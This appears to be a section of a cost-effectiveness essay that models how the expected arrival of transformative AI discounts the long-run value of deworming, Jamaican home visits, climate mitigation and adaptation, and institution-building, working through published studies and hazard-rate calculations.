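The benefit streams used so far are hypothetical. Two experiments, one with deworming pills in Kenyan schools and the other with home visits to Jamaican toddlers, have followed children far enough into adulthood to measure their earnings. They help to show how long the benefits take to begin and whether they then grow or fade. The late-AI share depends on both, but not on the overall size of the benefits, because it is a ratio.

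### School deworming in Kenya

Intestinal worms can stunt children's growth and make them anaemic, and the pills cost less than a dollar per child per year. A charity treated pupils at 75 primary schools in Busia, western Kenya, where over 90% of children had worms. It couldn't afford to start everywhere at once, so 25 schools started in 1998, another 25 in 1999 and the last 25 in 2001. Children in the first two groups got 2.4 more years of treatment, on average, than children in the last.

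Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021), in *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, tracked about 7,500 of these pupils and interviewed them roughly 10, 15 and 20 years after the programme began. In the last round they reached 84% of those still alive. These are the differences between the early-treated and late-treated groups:

| Outcome | When measured | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
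| Household consumption per person | 15 and 20 years | +14% | 0.058 |
| Household earnings per person | 20 years | +18% | 0.069 |
| Individual earnings | 10, 15 and 20 years | +6.5% | 0.297 |

(The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the extra treatment had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

The researchers chose consumption and individual earnings in advance as their two main outcomes, and acknowledge that neither result is significant at conventional levels. Almost all of the gain went to pupils older than 12 when the programme began. They consumed 46% more than their comparison group, while younger pupils consumed 8% less than theirs, though the 8% gap could easily be chance. The researchers had predicted that age would hardly matter by the 20-year round. They suggest that schooling explains part of the pattern, since treatment gave older pupils almost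 half a year of extra education and younger ones almost none. I would still be cautious about a subgroup result that contradicted the researchers' prediction.

Worm infections were also unusually common in Busia, especially when the programme started, during the floods of the 1997–98 El Niño. Hamory and colleagues expect smaller effects where fewer children are infected. Trials elsewhere have found little short-run benefit from treating whole schools. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review that covers the dispute, cites two recent estimates of the average weight gain, 0.11 kg and 0.13 kg, and only the second is clearly above zero. It is hard to see how such a small change in health could raise adult incomes by a tenth.

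GiveWell heavily discounts the Kenyan result. It pools the rounds into an income gain of about 11% and counts only 13% of that, or 1.4%. When it removed deworming from its list of top charities, it still called the programmes highly cost-effective because there is "a small chance" of large income gains later in life (quoted in Devex, *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*).

### Home visits in Jamaica

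The Jamaican trial was much smaller but tested a more intensive programme. It enrolled 129 stunted children aged 9 to 24 months in poor parts of Kingston, and 127 completed it. Between 1987 and 1989, health aides visited half the families for an hour a week, showed mothers how to play and talk with their toddlers, and left homemade toys. Some children also received extra food, which had no lasting effect, so the researchers compare all the children who got the visits with all those who didn't.

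Gertler, Heckman and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of the Jamaica Early Childhood Stimulation Intervention on Labor Market Outcomes*, located 95 of the 127 participants at about age 31. They report that the visits raised wages by 43% and earnings by 37%, but their results table lists those two figures as effect sizes in standard deviations. Its estimates for log wages and log earnings are 0.41 and 0.39, or gains of about 51% and 48%.

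Either way the gains are very large, but the estimates come from only 75 people with wage data and 90 with earnings data. The p-values are 0.04 and 0.05 from one-sided tests, which can detect only a gain. A two-sided test like the one used in Kenya would roughly double them, so the Jamaican result is about as strong statistically as the Kenyan consumption result. The researchers also excluded one person who earned 35 times the average, but a rank-based test that included that person still found a gain.

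Nearly all of the benefit went to women, whereas in Kenya the estimates were larger for men. The Jamaican men's gain in earnings was small and not statistically significant. The visits had no effect on whether people had a job, but they added about three-quarters of a year of schooling, again mostly for women.

The effect may also have grown with age. The published estimate is that the treated group earned 25% more at 22. But an earlier working paper on the same follow-up, *Labor Market Returns to Early Childhood Stimulation*, put the gain at 42%, so it isn't clear how much of the later increase is real.

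### GiveWell's schedule

GiveWell's deworming model starts the income gains 8 years after treatment, when it assumes the average child begins work, and runs them for 40 years. For a long time, the model kept the annual gain constant. A constant gain over years 8 to 48 closely reproduces Delaney's sensitivity results (cuts of 47% and 20% at discount rates of 7% and 5%, compared with his 45–46% and 19%), so it is a good approximation of the model he used.

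The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, challenged the assumption that the gain stays constant. It calculated that the benefits in the Kenyan data shrink by around 12% a year, which would cut their total value by 60%. After Alex Cohen of GiveWell argued for a higher starting value, the estimated cut fell to 10–30%.

The disagreement arises partly because the gain hardly changed in dollars but shrank as a percentage of income. Treated pupils earned $87, $83 and $85 a year more than the comparison group in the three survey rounds, while the comparison group's average earnings rose from $330 to $2,133. The gain therefore fell from 26% of income to 4%. GiveWell counts income gains as percentages, so the gain appears to decay rapidly. Some of the fall is probably an artefact, because a quarter of the sample was still in school in the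 first round, and the surveys included farm profits only from the second.

*GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (2023) gives half the weight to a constant 1.4% gain in income and half to a gain that falls from about 1.6% after 10 years to 1.3% after 20 and keeps falling at that pace. This compromise lowered the estimated value of deworming by 10%. GiveWell had also looked at ten other long-run studies of childhood programmes or conditions. The effect on income shrank over time in three, grew in two and followed no clear pattern in five, so GiveWell had little reason to assume rapid decay.

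The model has probably not changed much since. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), a review of its grants for deworming in India, did not change the lifetime income effects.

### The calculation

The flat schedule is the easiest to check by hand. Its benefit is one unit a year from year 8 to year 48, stopping when TAI arrives. Each step below uses the baseline 5% hazard rate and 25-year cutoff. The second column uses GiveWell's 4% discount rate. The third removes the 1.4 percentage points of that rate assigned to temporal uncertainty, in case all of them were meant to account for AI.

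| Step | 4% discount rate | 2.6% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| A. Value if TAI never arrives | (0.7261 − 0.1466) / 0.04 = 14.5 | (0.8122 − 0.2871) / 0.026 = 20.2 |
| B. Expected value | (0.4868 − 0.0133) / 0.09 = 5.26 | (0.5444 − 0.0260) / 0.076 = 6.82 |
| C. Retained value, B / A | 36% | 34% |
| D. Late worlds, years 8 to 25 | 0.2865 × (0.7261 − 0.3679) / 0.04 = 2.57 | 0.2865 × (0.8122 − 0.5220) / 0.026 = 3.20 |
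| E. Late worlds, years 25 to 48 | (0.1054 − 0.0133) / 0.09 = 1.02 | (0.1496 − 0.0260) / 0.076 = 1.63 |
| F. Late-AI share, (D + E) / B | 68% | 71% |

In step A, 0.7261 is e^(−0.04 × 8), the discount factor for year 8, and 0.1466 is the factor for year 48. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by the discount rate gives the total discounted benefits between those years. Step B does the same with the hazard rate added to the discount rate, so 0.4868 is e^(−0.09 × 8). Step D multiplies the discounted benefits from before the cutoff by 0.2865, the chance of a late world. In step E, the combined rate already includes the survival probability.

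The 68% share is well above the 51% for a stream that starts immediately. TAI has a 33% chance of arriving in the first eight years, before the programme has raised anyone's income. A funder who became certain that TAI would arrive within 25 years should lower the value from 5.3 units to 2.3, a 55% cut. The same news would cut the value of the immediate stream by 32%.

These reductions are large, but so are the other uncertainties. GiveWell's best guess is that its Indian deworming grants were 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with a middle range of 2 to 16 times. If all of that value came from later income, the AI timeline would reduce the 8 times to about 3, or to just under 4 if the 1.4 points already accounted for AI. Both figures are within GiveWell's existing range but below the 10 times it currently looks for.

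Changing the shape of the stream matters less than one might expect:

| Schedule | Retained value | Late-AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, years 8 to 48 | 36% | 68% |
| Flat, years 8 to 63 | 33% | 69% |
| GiveWell's compromise on decay | 38% | 67% |
| Flat, years 10 to 25 | 44% | 65% |
| From year 8, shrinking 12% a year | 52% | 55% |

(The second row allows for savings that people spend after they retire. The third assumes a decline of 2.1% a year in the half that fades, which follows from the rounded 1.6% and 1.3%.)

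Hamory and colleagues used the fourth schedule to calculate the return on deworming earnings, as a deliberately cautious assumption. Its benefits stop after year 25, yet 65% of the value comes from worlds where TAI takes longer than that to arrive. A pupil who starts to benefit in year 10 gets the full amount only if TAI is about 15 more years away, and in most worlds with early TAI it arrives sooner.

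### Programmes for newborns

Suppose instead that a programme treats newborns, who start work at 18 and then earn more for 40 years. The Jamaican toddlers were close to this, since most of them were between one and two when the visits began. The conditional values show what the extra ten years of waiting do:

| TAI arrives | Deworming, years 8 to 48 | Newborn programme, years 18 to 58 |
|---|---|---|
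| In 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| In 15 years | 4.4 | 0 |
| In 25 years | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| In 40 years | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Never | 14.5 | 9.7 |

The newborn programme has zero value if TAI arrives within the first 18 years, assuming no benefits survive its arrival. The calculation counts only earnings before TAI, and the child will not yet have started work, so even large gains in schooling add nothing. The baseline probability of arrival in this period is 59%.

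The programme's expected value is 2.1 units, 22% of the 9.7 units it would be worth without TAI. The late-AI share is 92%. If the effect instead grew from 25% to 37% at about age 31, as the published Jamaican estimates suggest, the late-AI share would be 93%.

This removes only the earnings benefit. In Jamaica, children who received the visits were ahead of the others in development by the end of the two years, and they took part in less violent crime up to age 22. Some of those benefits come early enough to matter on most AI timelines, and an analysis that measures only adult earnings leaves them out.

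A slow spread of AI would also help. If TAI takes ten years to reach the places where these children live, the lag cancels the ten extra years of waiting, and the newborn programme has the same share (68%) and retained value (36%) as deworming without a lag. The two programmes match for any timeline, because a newborn's earnings in year 18 then depend on TAI not arriving anywhere in the first eight years, just as a pupil's earnings in year 8 do without a lag.

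### When a programme also saves lives

Malaria prevention saves some children's lives now, and it probably helps many others earn more later because they had fewer bouts of illness. In an invented example, a programme for very young children would be worth 100 units if TAI never came: 60 from lives saved and 40 from later income on the newborn schedule.

The income part is the easy one. It retains 22% of its 40 units, or 8.8, and 8.1 of those come from late worlds.

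An analyst can count the lives saved in two ways. The first credits the whole value of a life in the year the child would have died. That year is now, so all 60 units count no matter when TAI arrives, and 29% of them (17.2 units) come from late worlds because 29% of worlds are late. The second spreads the 60 units over the years the child goes on to live, say 60 years, discounted at 4% like everything else. If those years stop counting when TAI arrives, only 29.2 units remain, and 51% of them come from late worlds.

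| How the lives count | Lives | Income | Total | Late-AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 60.0 | 8.8 | 68.8 | 37% |
| As years lived, with a 10% chance that TAI kills everyone | 56.9 | 8.8 | 65.7 | 38% |
| As years lived, with none counted after TAI | 29.2 | 8.8 | 38.0 | 60% |

The first and last rows differ because they rest on different assumptions about life after TAI. If a saved child's later years are worth as much as they would have been without AI, adding them up year by year gives the same 60 units and the same 37% share. Counting a life all at once therefore amounts to assuming that TAI leaves its value unchanged. The last row counts a healthy 20-year-old in a world with TAI as if she had died, which makes sense only if TAI is certain to kill everyone.

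The middle row seems the most reasonable, and it is very close to the first. For a programme that mainly saves lives, I would count the lives at once and reduce them by the chance of extinction. GiveWell's 1.4% discount on health benefits is a mild version of this. At that rate the last row becomes more extreme, at 67%, because distant years carry more weight.

The share of expected value from late worlds also depends on how the 100 units are split. If later income made up 60 of them instead of 40, the share with lives counted at once would rise from 37% to 44%. In the first row, income supplies only an eighth of the expected value but about a third of the value from late worlds.

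### Which assumption matters most

The table below shows the late-AI share for the two income programmes as we change one assumption at a time. The high hazard rate fits the expert panel's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 if a change as large as electricity counts as TAI, and the low rate fits them if it does not.

| Assumption changed | Deworming | Newborn programme |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 68% | 92% |
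| Discount rate of 2.6% instead of 4% | 71% | 93% |
| Benefits shrink 12% a year instead of staying flat | 55% | 85% |
| Hazard rate of 3.1% instead of 5% | 81% | 95% |
| Hazard rate of 8.6% instead of 5% | 47% | 83% |
| Half of the later income gain survives TAI instead of none | 39% | 40% |

The newborn programme's share depends far more on how much of the benefit survives TAI than on any other assumption. For deworming, survival matters about as much as the timeline. It moves the share by 29 points, while switching between the two hazard rates moves it by 34. The 50% survival in the last row is what Latham-Proença's model of slow catch-up growth implies for a wage gain, and the probabilities invented in the previous section gave 20%. Even at 20%, the newborn programme's share falls to 58%. A funder who wants to know how far a childhood programme depends on late AI should therefore first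 ask what a better-educated adult will be able to earn in a poor country after TAI arrives, and consider discount rates last.

The baseline timeline divides the value of deworming by about 2.8. GiveWell divides the income gain measured in the Kenyan experiment by almost 8 because it is sceptical of the result. This discount has no effect on the late-AI share, but it means that a better estimate of the true effect on income could change the case for deworming more than any revision to the AI timeline in the table.

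## Climate mitigation and adaptation

Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions this year prevents harm for centuries because the gas stays in the air so long, whereas the income gains from deworming a child end when that child retires. Most of the harm prevented by cutting emissions would fall after the dates when forecasters expect TAI. Some measures to adapt to a warmer climate bring benefits within a year or two, while others take as long as a childhood programme.

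### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the harm done by emitting one extra tonne of CO2. To estimate it, economists project population, income and emissions far into the future, run a climate model with and without the extra tonne, put a dollar value on the difference in each year, and discount those yearly damages to a present value. Avoiding the tonne prevents those damages, so the social cost of carbon is the value of an avoided tonne conditional on TAI never arriving.

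Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, used the GIVE model to simulate 10,000 possible futures to 2300. Their preferred estimate of the social cost of CO2 averages $185 a tonne, with a 5–95% range of $44 to $413. Deaths from heat account for $90 of the average, lost harvests for $84, energy bills for $9 and rising seas for $2. This estimate uses a discount rate that starts at 2% and moves with economic growth. A starting rate of 1.5% raises the average to $308, and a rate of 3% lowers it to $80.

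In *Calculating the “Social Cost of Carbon” with the GIVE Model*, Frei, Dayaratna and Gae (2025) stopped the model early to see when the damages occur. Ending the run in 2150 removes 41% of the social cost of carbon at the 2% discount rate. They wrote the paper for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that wants governments to stop using the measure, but their full run matches the published totals to within a dollar, so their numbers are usable.

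They also ran the model at constant discount rates, and these runs reveal the shape of the stream, because a higher rate leaves mainly the early damages. The median results for a tonne emitted in 2020 are $121, $59, $22 and $12 at rates of 2%, 3%, 5% and 7%. Damage that starts at zero and rises by five cents every year until 2300 gives $124, $57, $21 and $11, which is close enough to work with. In this table the last column comes from Frei and colleagues, and the two before it use the straight line to divide up the damages before 2150:

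| Starting discount rate | Social cost of carbon | After 2050 | After 2100 | After 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $308 | 94% | 71% | 51% |
| 2% | $185 | 90% | 62% | 41% |
| 2.5% | $118 | 86% | 52% | 32% |

### The late-AI share of an avoided tonne

If the yearly benefit rises in a straight line from zero, its value without TAI is proportional to 1 / r², where r is the discount rate. Adding the hazard rate h changes that to 1 / (r + h)², so the retained value is (r / (r + h))², the square of the figure for a flat stream. Writing m for r + h and L for the cutoff, the late-AI share is

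(1 + mL) × e^(−mL) + e^(−hL) × (m/r)² × (1 − (1 + rL) × e^(−rL))

The first term covers benefits after the cutoff, and the second covers benefits before it in worlds where TAI comes late. In the baseline they are 34% and 38%, which total 73% when added before rounding.

| Discount rate | Flat stream: retained value | Flat stream: late-AI share | Avoided tonne: retained value | Avoided tonne: late-AI share |
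|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 57% | 8% | 79% |
| 4% | 44% | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| 7% | 58% | 46% | 34% | 64% |

The 2% row fits Rennert and colleagues' estimate of $185 per tonne. Adding a 5% hazard to a 2% discount rate gives a combined rate of 7%, and the Heritage runs average $14 at a constant 7%. The $185 tonne is therefore worth about $14 to someone who holds the baseline timeline and thinks climate damage stops mattering when TAI arrives. The 7% row is roughly GiveWell's rate for gains measured in dollars, so the $185 isn't directly comparable with a GiveWell estimate even before accounting for AI.

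The straight line describes a tonne emitted in 2020. A tonne emitted in 2030 does harm sooner after it is emitted, because the world is already warmer. The Heritage figures for 2030 fit a stream of harm that starts at about 35 cents a year, which lowers the baseline share from 73% to 65%. But climate charities mostly work by changing policy or technology, which takes time. If a grant's first avoided tonnes are ten years away and their harm follows the 2030 stream, the share is 84% and the retained value is 15%.

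The value of avoided emissions is also unusually sensitive to the chance that TAI never comes. On the earlier timeline with a 20% chance of "never", the tonne's share is 86% at a 4% discount rate, and two-thirds of its value comes from the "never" worlds alone, compared with 41% for the flat stream.

AI timelines affect how much a well-known criticism of the $185 estimate should worry a funder. In Rennert and colleagues' median projection, the world still emits 17 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100, and emissions decline slowly afterwards. The forum commenter jackva, who manages the climate fund at the charity Founders Pledge and so has an interest in higher estimates, calls this implausible for a century that is richer than ours and suffering from the warming. He thinks it could inflate estimates that use very low discount rates by a factor of five or more. At a 2% discount rate and the baseline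 AI timeline, only 3% of an avoided tonne's value comes from damages after 2100, so correcting them would change little. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI never arrives, that share is nearly half. A funder who reduces the estimate to account for AI and then again for jackva's reasons will subtract many of the same damages twice.

### Two adaptation projects

Early-warning systems use weather forecasts to alert hospitals and the public before a heatwave or an outbreak. World Resources Institute's *Early Climate Health Investments Generate 68-Fold Gains in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) estimates that such climate health services return $4 to $68 for every dollar. BriefGlance's summary of the study, *Rockefeller Foundation-Backed Study Shows 68x Returns on Climate Health Investments*, reports that heatwave warnings in Indian cities return $50 per dollar, and that a full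 package of services costs $18 million a year in a country of 25 million people, or 72 cents per person.

Suppose a donor pays for five years of warnings after one year of setting up. In the baseline, the project retains 85% of its value and has a late-AI share of 34%, slightly above the 29% chance of a late world. Setting up may take longer than a year. *Adapting to Climate Related Health Risks* (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026) cites a survey in which only 23% of 101 health ministries had surveillance systems that included weather data. If setting up takes three years, the project retains 76% of its value and the late-AI share rises to 37%.

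The running costs are also yearly, and a donor can stop paying them when transformative AI arrives. Each year's spending buys roughly that year's protection, so the return per dollar hardly depends on when that happens.

A flood wall is different because nearly all the money is spent at the start. A hypothetical wall costs 8 units, takes five years to build, and then prevents one unit of damage a year for fifty years. Without TAI, its benefits are worth 17.7 units, or 2.2 times its cost. With the baseline timeline, they are worth 7.0 units, which is less than its cost. Its late-AI share is 62%, or 66% if the damage it prevents grows by 2% a year because the sea is rising and the town behind the wall is getting richer.

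| Project | When it helps | Retained value | Late-AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning system, five-year grant | Years 1 to 6 | 85% | 34% |
| Flood wall | Years 5 to 55 | 40% | 62% |
| Flood wall, growing benefits | Years 5 to 55 | 34% | 66% |
| Avoided tonne of CO2 | From now, rising for centuries | 20% | 73% |

### Does early AI favour adaptation?

The timeline mostly favours adaptation over mitigation, but the length of a project matters more than whether it counts as adaptation. In the baseline case, accounting for the timeline makes the warning system about four times as attractive relative to an avoided tonne of emissions, but the flood wall only twice as attractive. A wall that took fifteen years to plan and build would lose most of that advantage.

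A fourfold shift can change whether mitigation or adaptation returns more per dollar. Rethink Priorities estimates that good climate charities avoid a tonne of emissions for about $2. If avoiding a tonne is worth $185, that is a return of about $92 per dollar, above the whole $4–$68 range for climate health services. If it is worth $14, the return is $7, and any service that returned more than about $8 per dollar before allowing for AI is now the better choice. These returns weren't all calculated the same way, and MatthewDahlhausen thinks the evidence for a similar estimate of $1–2 a tonne is weak. If the true cost is high enough, adaptation returns more even before allowing for AI.

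Some funders are moving towards adaptation for reasons unrelated to AI timelines, such as tight budgets and immediate crises. Carbon Trust's *Increased focus on climate adaptation and development should not sideline emissions reduction* warns them against postponing emissions cuts. If climate damage stops mattering once TAI arrives, a funder who expects TAI soon has a stronger reason to ignore that warning than any the Carbon Trust discusses.

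### If AI makes carbon removal cheap

The $14 figure depends on that proviso. At a 2% discount rate, 92% of an avoided tonne's value comes after TAI arrives, so if even 9% of that later value survives, the tonne is worth about twice as much as it would be if none did.

The usual reason for expecting nothing to survive is that advanced AI would find a cheap way to take CO2 back out of the air. But even then a tonne avoided today isn't worthless, because nobody has to pay to remove it. If removal costs P dollars a tonne after TAI, and someone does pay for it, the avoided tonne saves P at that point. Averaged over arrival dates and discounted at 2%, the saving is worth 5/7 of P today:

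| Price of removal after TAI | Value of a tonne avoided now | Retained value | Late-AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $14 | 8% | 79% |
| $20 | $28 | 15% | 48% |
| $100 | $85 | 46% | 28% |

So "AI will make removal cheap" is a good argument against cutting emissions only if "cheap" means a few dollars a tonne. Removal at $100 would be a great achievement and would still leave the avoided tonne with nearly half its value. (If nobody paid for removal, the damages would continue and the tonne could be worth more than that.)

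Removing CO2 from the air for a few dollars a tonne is hard because it takes so much energy. Current emissions are about 42 billion tonnes a year, based on Rennert and colleagues' remark that 17 billion is roughly 40% of today's level. At $20 a tonne, removing one year's emissions would cost about $850 billion. Even in theory, separating a tonne of CO2 from ordinary air takes at least about 120 kilowatt-hours, so one year's emissions would take at least 5,000 terawatt-hours, more electricity than the United States uses in a year. Real machines need several times that minimum. AI could design better machines and help build the power stations, but it can't reduce the minimum energy required.

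Climate damage would also continue while all this was being built. If TAI ends the damage ten years after it arrives, avoiding a tonne of emissions retains 13% of its value at a 2% discount rate. With a twenty-year lag, it retains 19%, or about $36. Slow construction therefore weakens the case against cutting emissions but doesn't overturn it.

### What a rich world can't undo

Some climate losses, such as deaths in heatwaves, are permanent, and cooling the planet again may not restore dead coral reefs or refreeze thawed permafrost. Rennert and colleagues leave out biodiversity and approximate only one tipping point, the rapid break-up of the Antarctic ice sheet. These losses raise the kept fraction for climate above what a purely economic model suggests.

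By contrast, higher incomes reduce heat deaths, the largest item in the $185, because people who can afford air conditioning die less often in hot weather. In a comment on Stein (2026), *New Research*, Vasco Grilo quotes a critique by David Friedman, who argues that allowing for rising incomes and a more realistic pattern of warming reduces the $90 for heat deaths to between $17 and $37. If TAI made poor countries rich, roughly 20–40% of the later heat damage might therefore remain, though this is a loose analogy because Friedman was describing ordinary growth. If the same share of all later damage remained, the tonne would retain between 27% and 45% of its value at a 2% discount rate, compared with 8% if none remained.

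Another argument for acting now is that a world already hit by droughts, migration and conflict might handle the arrival of TAI badly. Rennert and colleagues don't count conflict or migration, so this harm would come on top of the $185. But cutting emissions today does very little for the climate of the 2030s. On the straight-line stream, only about $4 of the $185 falls in the first 14 years, which is the median wait for TAI in the baseline. The argument therefore supports emissions cuts mainly in worlds where TAI arrives late. For stability during an early AI transition, warning systems, drought relief and food reserves are a better use of the money.

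### Rethink Priorities on climate and global health

Few published comparisons of climate with other causes address any of this. Rethink Priorities' *Can Climate Change Be More Cost-Effective than the Best GHD Interventions?* compares donations to high-risk climate funds with the best global health and development (GHD) giving. Counting only deaths from heat and air pollution, it finds that climate giving saves a life for about $10,000, compared with roughly $1,600 to $2,550 for the global health benchmarks.

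Adding economic damage brings climate closer. The brief revalues a GIVE figure of $195 a tonne by counting every life equally, wherever and whenever it is lost, and giving more weight to a dollar lost by a poorer person. The result is about $1,600 a tonne in Coefficient Giving's units, and dividing by $2 a tonne gives a return of about 800 to 1. Allowing for tipping points raises the return to 1,000. If warming slows economic growth as well as reducing output in the years it strikes, the return is between 2,000 and 5,000.

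Coefficient Giving's funding bar was 2,000 when Rethink Priorities made the comparison. Stein, who runs the climate charity evaluator Giving Green and sits on Rethink Priorities' board, presented the research on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026 and noted that the bar had since fallen to 1,000. Against the new bar, climate looks competitive even without growth effects.

Rethink Priorities sets pure time preference (the impatience part of the Ramsey formula) to zero, so it discounts economic losses only for growth and does not discount lives. Tom Vargas, who worked on the research, puts the effective rate for economic losses at about the rate of economic growth. He also says that the growth multipliers come from studies with their own discount rates, which the team did not harmonise, so the 2,000 and 5,000 figures are less reliable than the 800.

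The brief does not adjust for AI timelines. The same organisation's Cross-Cause Fund cuts work outside AI by a flat 40%, which would take the 1,000 to 600. On the baseline timeline, even that cut is too small. If nothing counts after arrival, climate work retains 8% of its value at a 2% discount rate, which takes 1,000 to 80 and the most favourable figure, 5,000, to 400. The malaria programme in the previous section retained 69%, which would take a global health grant at the new bar to 690. The real figure for climate is somewhat higher than 80, because deaths from air pollution happen soon after the fuel burns. Growth effects lower it, since they compound and arrive later still.

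If half the climate damage after TAI arrives still counts, an avoided tonne retains 54% of its value, and the estimate for climate giving with tipping points included is 540. With the lower growth multiplier, the estimate rises to 1,080, above the malaria programme's. The ranking therefore depends on how much warming would still harm a world with TAI and on the disputed effect of warming on growth.

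Stan Pinsent made much the same point in the comments, writing that counting effects well beyond the next century looks questionable to anyone who expects AI-powered growth to make the world far more resilient. Stein mostly agreed, but was less optimistic that damages would fall to zero while temperatures stayed high. Abbie Clare, a co-author of the research, doubted that a richer future would protect everyone, particularly farmers in poor countries. None of them estimated the size of this effect.

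Stein also reported second-hand that Coefficient Giving had calculated its own figure of about $700 a tonne, leaving out damages after roughly 2100. This cutoff works as a crude allowance for TAI, though Stein says its purpose was to match the fixed horizon used for other programmes. It is far too small an allowance on the baseline timeline, because it still counts all damage before then in full.

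Stein's argument includes AI only as a source of donations. He expects employees of AI companies to give heavily to global health and little to climate, which would use up the best opportunities in global health first. He may be right, but the AI progress that makes those donors rich also shortens the time before avoided emissions lose their value, an effect his argument leaves out.

Climate researchers face a similar problem in deciding how to spend their own time. The preprint *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* warns that technological risks from AI may materialise sooner than many climate impacts. It examines how three broad AI scenarios change the relative value of near-term and long-term research, without recommending a single response, and also considers changes to graduate education. The benefits of training a doctoral student who starts now and expects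 a forty-year career are spread over decades, much like those of the deworming programme. If transformative AI arrives early, a project on next decade's heatwaves would retain far more of its value than one on sea levels in 2200.

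## Institution-building

For a court, a regulator or a new field of research, analysts have no equivalent of the Kenyan wage surveys or the climate models behind the social cost of carbon. Nobody publishes estimates of what an anti-corruption court is worth in its first, tenth and fiftieth years. Many campaigns to create such a court fail, a new court may need years to change how officials behave, and a later government can abolish it. An analyst has to estimate the benefits over time from evidence on how long institutions take to work and how long they last, and guess the rest.

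### Building the stream

The benefit a funder should expect in any year is a product of four things:

Expected benefit in year t = p × b × (fraction of full strength reached by year t) × (chance the institution still exists in year t)

Here p is the chance that the campaign succeeds and b is the yearly value of the institution at full strength. Neither affects the late-AI share or retained value, so a funder who doesn't know whether the court has a 5% or a 50% chance of being founded can still calculate how much of its value depends on late AI. Both quantities depend on timing, and two bodies of research give some idea of it.

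One question is how long institutions take to show results. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that a move to democracy raises income per person by about 20% over the next 25 years. Earlier research had mostly found no effect or a negative one. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the fact that dictatorships tend to fall during recessions, so new democracies start out poor. They therefore compared each country that democratised with others whose income had recently followed a similar path.

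The preferred estimate is a gain of 16.9% after 25 years, rising towards 21% in the long run. The margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, and the other methods in the same table give gains of 9% to 30%. The path of the gain is more useful here than its size. The estimated coefficients imply a gain of about 6% after five years and 10% after ten, so the effect takes about 11 years to reach half its full strength. The curve 1 − e^(−0.0635t) closely fits the share of the full effect reached after t years.

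Acemoglu describes a slower start in MIT News' *Democracy fosters economic growth*, where he says new democracies aren't appreciably richer after five or six years and are only a little richer after 10 to 15. He is describing countries still recovering from the recession that brought down the dictatorship. A funder should use the faster path, because the recession would have happened anyway.

The other body of research concerns lifetimes. In Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half of constitutions live more than 19 years. If the yearly chance of ending is constant, that makes it about 3.65%. An earlier paper, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), counts 792 constitutions since 1789, of which governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82. The abstract of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* on the University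 of California's site gives a mean of 17 years, which would make the yearly rate 5.9%. (Things that fail at a constant rate have a mean lifetime longer than the median, so the 17 years probably counts constitutions still in force only up to their present age.)

Institutions can survive when a constitution is replaced. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced. If each replacement kept half the value of the old text, the value would decay at about 1.8% a year instead of 3.65%. Democracy also seems to last longer than individual constitutions. Acemoglu and colleagues count 71 reversals against about 3,600 country-years of democracy with income data, or roughly 2% a year. That average includes old democracies such as Britain, and new ones are probably more fragile.

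### One example, and what decay does to it

Suppose a foundation backs a five-year campaign for an independent anti-corruption court, with a 20% chance of success. The court would be worth 5 units a year at full strength, so the campaign's expected full-strength value is 1 unit a year. The court's value builds up along the democracy curve, and the court has a 3.65% chance of being abolished each year. The 20% is invented, and the research above can't supply a real figure, because Acemoglu and colleagues measure the effects of democratisation, not how often a grant brings it about.

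With the baseline discount rate and hazard rate:

- If TAI never arrives, the campaign is worth 0.819 × (1/0.0765 − 1/0.14) = 4.85 units. The 0.819 discounts the five-year wait, 0.0765 is the discount rate plus the decay rate, and 0.14 adds the build-up rate.
- With the AI timeline, it is worth 0.638 × (1/0.1265 − 1/0.19) = 1.68 units, because the 5% hazard joins each of the rates. Retained value is 35%.
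- Late worlds supply 0.83 units before year 25 and 0.33 afterwards, so the late-AI share is 1.16 / 1.68, or 69%.

These figures are almost the same as deworming's 68% and 36%. Here is what happens when the decay rate changes:

| Yearly chance of ending | Half are gone after | Expected value | Retained value | Late-AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 2.93 | 23% | 76% |
| 2% | 35 years | 2.12 | 30% | 72% |
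| 3.65% | 19 years | 1.68 | 35% | 69% |
| 5.9% | 12 years | 1.28 | 40% | 65% |
| 10% | 7 years | 0.84 | 46% | 59% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 0.39 | 55% | 51% |

Decay works like a higher discount rate, so the share of expected value that depends on transformative AI arriving late is largest for the most durable institutions. But that share changes by only 25 percentage points across the table, while expected value falls by a factor of more than seven. How long an institution is expected to last therefore affects its expected value much more than it affects that share.

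The wait at the beginning affects the share more. If the campaign takes ten years instead of five, the share rises from 69% to 81% and retained value falls to 27%. If the court instead works at full strength from the day it opens, the share is 56%. The calculation also slightly understates the court's value by assuming that all the gains vanish when the court does. If they faded as gradually as they built up, the share would be 71%.

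A founder has some control over how quickly an institution decays. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer, sometimes by decades, when the public helps draft or approve them and when they are easy to amend. Cutting the court's yearly risk from 3.65% to 2% would raise the campaign's expected value by about a quarter.

### An institution that is there when AI arrives

The court resembles a deworming programme in the respects discussed so far, but it might also change how TAI's arrival goes, which deworming and emissions cuts do little to affect. For example, it could stop a president from using AI surveillance to stay in office. An institution of this kind can therefore be worth more if TAI arrives early than if it never arrives.

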